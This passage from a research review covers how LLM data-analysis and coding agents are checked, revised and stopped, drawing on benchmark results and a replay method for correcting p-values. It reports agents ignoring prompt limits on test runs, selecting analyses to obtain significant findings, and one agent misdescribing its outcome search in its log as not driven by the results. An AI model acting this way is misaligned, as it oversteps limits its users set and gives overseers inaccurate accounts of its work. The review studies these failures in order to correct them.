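The researchers first ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in a plain loop, then added a planning step and a verification step. In the planning step, the model writes down the goals, the likely input files and the topics the answer must cover. The verification step can send the work back. With both steps added, the share of relevant hazards the model mentioned rose from 0.74 to 0.90, and its overall score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.82 in the plain loop at about four times the list price.

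Chen and Arifuzzaman attributed 57% of the 0.18-point rise in the score to planning, 48% to accepting answers that the plain harness had rejected over a formatting mistake, and only 6% to sending work back for a retry. These shares add up to more than 100% because the new steps also made some tasks worse. The formatting share makes it harder to tell how much the questions helped. When they corrected for it as well as their records allowed, the plain loop's score rose to between 0.74 and 0.84. They couldn't make the same correction for the share of hazards mentioned.

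Planning also may not help with every hazard. In the plain loop, Haiku and Sonnet together missed 1 of 38 chances to flag a unit problem but 36 of 37 to flag a file whose format didn't match its documentation. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained nothing from the added steps. The scoring searches answers for keywords, so a model can get credit for mentioning a hazard without dealing with it properly.

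### Which check fits which error

Each of the four checks compares the analysis with something different, so they should catch different errors. The entries below are inferences from how each check works, because the studies didn't test all four on the same mistakes.

| Error | RADAR's query checks | Comparing the query with the request | Rebuilding from the description | Asking about hazards first |
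|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter says "United States" but the column says "USA" | Yes, with a complete list of values | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| The file contains patient 3 twice | No | No | Only if the second model removes repeats unprompted | Likely, if the model asks about repeated rows |
| The user wants revenue per customer and gets total revenue | No | Likely | No | Possible |
| The description excludes trial accounts but the code includes them | No | Likely, if the request excludes them | Likely | Unlikely |

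None of these checks covers all four errors, and a misread definition could get past every one of them.

### Scoring every step

A verifier that can run its own code could in principle catch any error in the table. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small verifier of this kind, DataPRM. It is a process reward model, which scores each step of an analysis instead of only the final answer.

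The researchers found that existing models of this kind, mostly trained on mathematics, make two opposite mistakes with data analysis. They approve steps that run but do the wrong thing. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a deforestation map, and the file saved without an error, but the zone wasn't in the picture. The models also often give very low scores to harmless failures, such as when an agent guesses a column name and gets an error message that gives it information about the file.

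DataPRM handles the first problem by running code to inspect the data and intermediate results, and it can also query documents and images. It handles the second by scoring each step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it contains a mistake that the agent can correct from the feedback, and 0 if it contains an error that ruins the rest of the analysis.

To test it, Qiu and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3-235B, write 16 analyses for each DABStep question and used different methods to choose one:

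| Method of choosing | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained on mathematics | 29.11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge | 36.89% |
| Majority vote | 38.00% |
| Qwen3-235B scoring its own steps | 39.77% |
| DataPRM | 40.89% |

DataPRM came first with only 4 billion parameters, but it beat a simple majority vote by just 13 questions out of 450. On 78 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, it picked a correct program for 20, compared with 18 for the majority vote. Its ability to run code seems to matter less than the researchers suggest. A version that only read the analyses scored 38.89% on DABStep, and one that could also run code scored 39.77%, a difference of four questions. The gap was larger, about 3 points, with only four analyses to choose from.

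The verifier used about 21,000 tokens per check. For a user who already has several independent analyses, choosing the most common answer takes far fewer tokens and works nearly as well.

### A checklist for practitioners

The checks below follow the order of the analysis, because a late check can pass on a table that an earlier mistake has already damaged. Each check is marked as experimentally supported or as ordinary good practice. Most of the experimental support comes from systems that combine several checks, so it doesn't show how much each one helps on its own.

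1. **Ask for the hazards first** (experimental support). Have the model write down what could be wrong with the data and what the answer has to cover before it writes any code. Compare the documentation with the actual file by hand, since both Claude models nearly always missed mismatches between them. The evidence for planning comes mainly from Claude Haiku 4.5.

2. **Find the missing-value codes** (good practice). Print the minimum, maximum and most common values of every column that matters, and look for entries such as -99, 9999 or "unknown". Counting empty cells isn't enough. *RADAR* (2025), a benchmark that shares only its name with the harness above, tests whether models notice missing data, outliers and inconsistent entries. Earlier benchmarks of this kind mostly assumed clean tables.

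3. **Check the units** (good practice). Confirm that every column in a sum or comparison uses the same unit. Capable models already flag most unit problems, so this may find little, but it takes only a minute.

4. **Compare filter values with the full column** (experimental support, as part of RADAR). List all the distinct values before filtering, and don't rely on a preview. Then ask whether the chosen values cover what the user meant, which the list can't answer.

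5. **Count rows before and after each join** (partial experimental support). Write down the expected number first. Two five-row rankings should give five rows, not 25. Count distinct patients or customers as well. RADAR's much lower rate of transformation errors supports checking joins in general, but Yan and colleagues didn't test row counts separately.

6. **Write out the denominator** (good practice). State who or what the total is divided by. In the eight-patient example, the three treated patients with scores have a total of 42 and a mean of 14. If the model replaces patient 4's missing score with zero, it divides by four and gets 10.5, which is below the control mean of 11 and reverses the conclusion. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* describes a related mistake in compliance reporting, where an agent counts all transactions instead of those in the regulated jurisdiction.

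7. **Test the method's assumptions and act on the result** (weak experimental support). Miao and colleagues included assumption checks in the example sessions that they used to train Fisher-R1, but the sessions taught several other habits too. Before the test runs, have the model state which method it will use if an assumption fails. GPT-5.4 found the extreme points in the tumor data and fitted a straight line anyway.

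8. **Recompute the main number by another route** (experimental support, but modest). Start from the original file and the user's question, preferably with a different model that hasn't seen the first code or description. A second analysis that starts from the first one's description will repeat its omissions. Investigate any disagreement, but don't treat agreement as proof. More than a third of the reproducible analyses in the AIRepr study were wrong.

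9. **Trace every claim to an output** (good practice). For each number in the report, find the run that printed it. For each causal statement, find the feature of the study's design that justifies it, because no output can. This check comes last because a claim can match the log and still be wrong, as in the London study of eye patients.

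## Deciding when to stop revising

With a long checklist, one can always find a reason for another round of revision. The decision to stop depends on more than accuracy, because each round takes time and money. If the analysis ends in a hypothesis test, revising it after seeing the result can also make the p-value less trustworthy.

### How many rounds an analysis needs

DS-STAR stops when its verifier judges the plan sufficient or when it reaches 20 rounds. On DABStep, Nam and colleagues counted an average of 3.0 rounds for easy questions and 5.6 for hard ones. More than half of the easy questions took a single round, so the others must have averaged at least five. The verifier accepted the first plan for only 2% of the hard questions.

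These counts overstate how much correction took place, because DS-STAR plans one step at a time and many rounds only add the next step. They also show when the verifier accepted the result, whether or not the answer was right, and more than half of the hard questions still ended with a wrong answer.

Nam and colleagues also tried limits of 5, 10 and 15 rounds, and accuracy on hard questions rose with each increase. When DS-STAR reaches the limit, it writes an answer from its unfinished plan, so a low limit mainly lowers accuracy on the questions that need the most steps. A high limit adds no rounds to questions where the verifier accepts the plan early.

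Round counts are much less useful for comparing different systems. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CODA-BENCH*, gave agents 1,009 questions based on Kaggle notebooks. The agents had to find the data themselves, in file systems that held 980 files on average, many of them on related topics. These are the results for GPT-5.5 in three harnesses:

| Harness | Rounds | Right files | Right answer | Tokens per question | Estimated cost |
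|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.8 | 74.9% | 60.3% | 381,000 | $1.39 |
| OpenHands | 18.1 | 82.1% | 59.7% | 155,000 | $0.65 |
| Mini-SWE-agent | 32.5 | 83.0% | 61.1% | 101,000 | $0.39 |

The systems' shares of correct answers are too close to tell apart with this many questions. Codex took the fewest rounds but used almost four times as many tokens as Mini-SWE-agent, because it used about 56,000 tokens per round and Mini-SWE-agent used about 3,000. A limit of ten rounds would have stopped the system that used the fewest tokens early and left the one that used the most mostly unaffected.

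Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that settles on the wrong files can't recover by revising its code. This is true almost by definition, unless the agent searches again, but one of their experiments shows how much the choice of files matters. When they gave agents the exact location of every file needed for 119 harder questions, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 improved from 45.4% to 73.1%, and OpenHands with GPT-5.5 improved from 44.5% to 68.9%.

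In a sample of failed runs, 44% of GPT-5.5's failures came from faulty analysis logic, 33% from wrong files, and only 6.5% from crashes and other runtime problems, where error messages help most. A user should therefore check which files the script reads before starting more rounds of debugging.

### Software repair with and without execution

The most direct evidence on whether execution is worth the resources it uses comes from software repair. *To Run or Not to Run* compares the same agents with different amounts of execution on 200 tasks from SWE-bench. Each task gives an agent a real bug report and the project's source code, and its repair must pass the benchmark's own tests. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

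Each agent attempted every task under five conditions. In the strictest one, the prompt told the agent not to run the project's tests or scripts, and the software that the project depends on was missing. Two conditions gave the agent a budget of one or three test runs. In the fourth, it could run anything but the prompt reminded it that runs cost money, and in the fifth there was no restriction. The table gives the percentage of bugs repaired, averaged over the benchmark's two halves:

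| Agent | No execution | Budget of one | Budget of three | Cost reminder | Unrestricted | Tokens saved by no execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 63.5 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 56–62% |
| Codex | 73.5 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 1–14% |
| OpenCode | 10.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 26–68% |

For the two commercial agents, banning execution lowered the success rate by 1.25 points on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ban also roughly halved the time Claude Code needed, but it saved Codex very little, because Codex used most of its tokens for things other than execution. For Claude Code, two attempts without execution cost less than one attempt with it, so the same budget could instead be spent on best-of-k.

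The experiment doesn't prove that execution makes no difference. The researchers compared the two extremes separately for each agent and each half of the benchmark, and in five of the six comparisons they had too few tasks to rule out a gap of 5 points. Claude Code also sometimes ignored the ban. When the researchers blocked the test commands outright on 100 tasks, it repaired 63% of the bugs, compared with 67% when unrestricted.

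The budgets worked even less well as limits, because they were only instructions in the prompt. With a budget of one, Claude Code launched about six test runs per task and OpenCode about twelve. OpenCode's best result can't be due to running fewer tests, because it ran at least as many as it did without a restriction. The prompt's wording may have helped, or the result may be partly luck.

Execution rarely changed whether a repair succeeded. Across 600 agent-task pairs, 29 repairs succeeded only with unrestricted execution and 24 succeeded only without it. Larger repairs did not benefit more from execution. Claude Code did better without it on the 13 tasks that required changes in four or more places, though that is too few tasks to establish much.

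The agents' own tests were a poor guide to when to stop. Of the failed repairs that each agent tested, 81% of Claude Code's and 100% of Codex's passed the agent's own tests at least once. An agent that stops as soon as its tests pass would have accepted all of these. OpenCode had a different problem, since only 11% of the failed repairs it tested ever passed one of its own tests.

### Why data analysis may need more runs

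A ban on execution limits agents less in software repair than it would in data analysis. The cause of a bug is in the source code, and the agents could still open and search every file. A model can't read a long table that way, so it has to run code to find problems like the -99 and the repeated row in the eight-patient file.

A bug report also describes what goes wrong, which gives the agent a place to start, whereas a question about data usually contains no hint of what is wrong with the file.

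The finding probably applies better to runs that only test code, once the model has a good profile of the data. This would fit o1-preview's small gain from self-debug on ScienceAgentBench, where the prompt included a preview of the files. The stricter control described earlier, in which the model queries the data freely but can't run its final script, would test this. Without that test, cutting the runs that inspect the data based on a SWE-bench result would be risky.

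### Why revising after seeing a p-value breaks its guarantee

A p-value comes with a guarantee. If there is no real effect, it will be 0.05 or lower in at most 5% of datasets. But this holds only if the choice of test did not depend on the data. Suppose a model runs 20 independent tests and none of the effects it is looking for exists. The chance of at least one false positive is:

```
1 - 0.95^20 = 0.64
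```

This is the Pass@k formula, with false positives in place of successes. Tests on the same dataset are usually related, so the chance of at least one false positive tends to be lower than 64%, but it can still be far above 5%.

The problem can arise with very few tests. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give an example with two possible analyses. An agent reports the first with probability 1 - p, where p is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise reports the second. If the first effect doesn't exist, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent reports the first analysis half the time. Among those reports, the chance of a p-value of u or lower is:

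```
(u - u²/2) / (1/2) = 2u - u²
```

For u = 0.05, this is 9.75%, nearly twice the nominal rate. Because the agent's selection rule is known here, replacing p with 2p - p² restores the guarantee. A p-value of 0.03 then becomes 0.059.

Correct repairs can cause the same distortion. In the eight-patient example, removing the repeated row is right however it changes the result. But if a model looks for repeated rows only when a result is not significant, and stops looking once it is, the reported results will be biased toward significance even if every repair is justified. Even a model trained to compute accurate p-values, such as Fisher-R1, can produce this bias.

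Real agents can select much more strongly than the agent in the example. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment program, each with 2,000 participants, and asked agents for a compelling and defensible finding. The program had no effect on anything in these trials, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and GPT-6 Luna in 98%.

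Asking for a compelling finding encourages selection, although the prompt also required the agents to discuss how exploratory the finding was. More debugging would not have helped, because Luna's finished programs were sound. When the researchers ran them on new datasets without an effect, only about 4 to 6% of the results were significant, which is about the rate expected by chance.

### Replaying the agent to correct the p-value

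Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly its choice of analysis depended on the result:

1. The agent analyzes the full dataset and reports a p-value, u, along with the program that computed it.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples, usually a tenth of the data, and run the program on each. They sort the subsamples into those with a p-value of u or lower and those with a higher one.
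3. They give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt. Each copy carries out its own analysis, describes it, and then judges whether it used the same statistical model and hypothesis as the original.
4. They count how often the copies chose the original analysis. This share is a1 on the subsamples with low p-values and a0 on the others.

The corrected p-value is:

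```
corrected p = u × a1 / (u × a1 + (1 - u) × a0)
```

The formula covers datasets that have no real effect and on which the agent would report this analysis. It estimates the share of them with a p-value of u or lower. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, a1 equals a0 and the p-value doesn't change. If the agent never chooses it when the result is weaker, a0 is zero and the corrected p-value is 1.

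One application used data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Luna was asked to report the most statistically compelling finding. It found that the increase had added about three employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. In nearly 3,000 replays, it chose the same analysis 12.6% of the time when the result was at least as strong and 7.2% of the time otherwise. The formula then gives an adjusted p-value of 0.043. Because the replays are themselves a sample, the researchers also calculated an upper bound. It was 0.052, so the finding was no longer significant by this stricter test.

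Another application concerned immigration and public support for welfare. Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose the one with the clearest negative estimate. In its log, Luna described the search as a breadth check that was not driven by the results. Yet it was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result was at least as strong as the original. The p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030, so the result remained significant.

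In tests without a real effect, the correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%. The rate was 4.2% for an artificial selection rule that the researchers knew exactly and 5.1% in the simulated employment trials. The researchers also shuffled or invented the treatment in data from three published studies. Luna reported significant results in 97% of these datasets before correction, and the correction lowered the rate to 5.9%.

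The price is a weaker test. The researchers added a real effect on employment to the simulated trials and measured how often each method detected something:

| Increase in employment | Test chosen in advance | Replay correction |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 87.9% |

Some of the loss arises because Luna occasionally chose an outcome that the program did not affect. But a user could do about as well with a much simpler method than the correction in the table, by letting the agent explore half the data and testing its finding once on the other half. Using half the data would lower a test's chance of detecting an effect from 78.8% to about 50%, or from 99.0% to about 86%. These figures assume that the agent picks an affected outcome from the first half, which it sometimes wouldn't. Splitting the data needs no replays, while the correction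 took 240 per dataset.

The replay method has other limits:

- **It needs an analysis that recurs.** With an open-ended prompt, an agent may rarely make the same choice twice. In the simulated trials without an effect, 19 of 99 analyses never reappeared in 640 replays.
- **It needs independent units**, such as people or whole countries. It doesn't yet cover time series or spatial data.
- **The agent must select in a similar way on small and large samples.** More replays can't fix a mismatch between the two.
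- **It relies on honest and accurate reports.** It doesn't detect coding errors or a badly chosen statistical model.
- **The prompt must not depend on the data.** If a user reads the result and asks for another version, the method can't account for the user's choice.
- **It corrects the p-value but not the size of the effect**, which selection also tends to exaggerate.

Some agents try to correct their own p-values by counting the tests they ran. In the restaurant study, Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay method gave 0.053. This correction is valid only if the list of tests is fixed before the agent sees the data, but Sol's list depended on what it found. Its count ranged from 6 to 194 across different subsamples.

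Selection also varies with the task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of it in the restaurant study, where it declined to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data, but it reported false positives in 74% of the simulated trials. Users therefore can't assume that an agent that behaved well on one dataset will behave well on the next.

### Gains on a score and gains on sealed data

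Many loops revise to improve a performance score, such as prediction error or profit, rather than to obtain a p-value. Some of the improvement may then be due to luck on the data used for scoring. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the improvement carried over to later data. Models wrote programs that ranked about 3,000 Chinese stocks each day, and a simulated account bought the 75 highest-ranked. In the iterative condition, a model could test up to five versions on data from 2022 and 2023 before committing to one. In the one-shot condition, it received no feedback on performance. The researchers then ran each final program once on data from 2024.

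They tested nine models at every level of reasoning effort, for 38 settings in each condition. Their main comparison pairs each model's best iterative result with its best one-shot result. However, they chose the best results by a total score in which 2024 counts for 70%, so the sealed year influenced the choice. Averaging their published results for all 38 settings avoids this problem:

| Gain from iterating | Best setting per model | All 38 settings |
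|---|---|---|
| Score on 2022–2023 | 10.4 points | 11.5 points |
| Score on 2024 | 5.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Annual return in 2024 | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Cases with a higher return in 2024 | 4 of 9 | 26 of 38 |

Between half and two thirds of the gain in score remained on the sealed year. The estimate is rough because the two scores combine the same measures differently. Iteration looks better in the matched comparison than in the researchers' own, especially on returns.

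Across the 38 settings, iteration raised the average return in 2024 from about -12% to -4%, which was still a loss, while an equal investment in every stock would have returned 17%. Only one iterative strategy beat 17%, and with 38 attempts, that result may be luck.

Progress during research also came early. In the nine models' best iterative runs, the median gain over the first working version was 6.5 percentage points of return by the second version and 7.0 by the end. Two runs that began with very poor strategies improved by more than 50 points. As in the accounting model, iteration helped most when there was an obvious error to fix. In only three of the nine runs, the model submitted its best-scoring version.

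The test covers only one year, and the best-scoring strategy did well largely by holding cash during a slump in early 2024, which might not help in another year. The models may also have learned from their training data how the market moved in 2024, and sealing the data can't prevent that. Qian and colleagues work for a company whose own trading strategy tops the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the models scoring poorly, though no obvious interest in the difference between the two conditions.

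### Setting the rules before the first run

If the analysis will end in a statistical test, the safest course is to write down the outcome, the comparison, the rules for excluding rows and the test itself before the model sees any results. The drawback is that these choices come before anyone knows what is wrong with the data.

In a randomized experiment, the user can shuffle the treatment labels among the participants and let the model debug its code on the shuffled data. The model can still find missing-value codes, repeated rows and crashes, but the results contain no information about the real effect. The user then runs the finished script once with the true labels.

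Holding out data makes more sense when the question is exploratory. The user splits the file at random before the first prompt, keeps all the rows for each patient or customer on the same side, and stores the held-out part outside the sandbox. The final script runs on it once. If the result is disappointing and the model revises the script, the held-out data no longer works as a test, and checking the new version requires fresh data. Splitting helps little when the whole study has eight patients. A result from such a small exploratory study is better reported as a hypothesis for the next one.

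The harness should log every analysis the model tries, because the model's own count is unreliable. Reporting the number of outcomes and specifications next to the main result lets readers see how much the model searched. Disclosing these numbers doesn't correct the p-value, for the same reason that Sol's count of 26 didn't.

The harness should also enforce the limit on rounds, since agents may ignore a budget that appears only in the prompt. A limit in tokens or dollars is easier to compare between systems than a number of rounds. Questions that need several files and many steps should have a higher limit. When a run reaches the limit, the harness should mark the answer as unfinished. Revisions guided by a performance score need a lower limit, and in Quant-Arena, stopping after two versions would have kept most of the typical gain.
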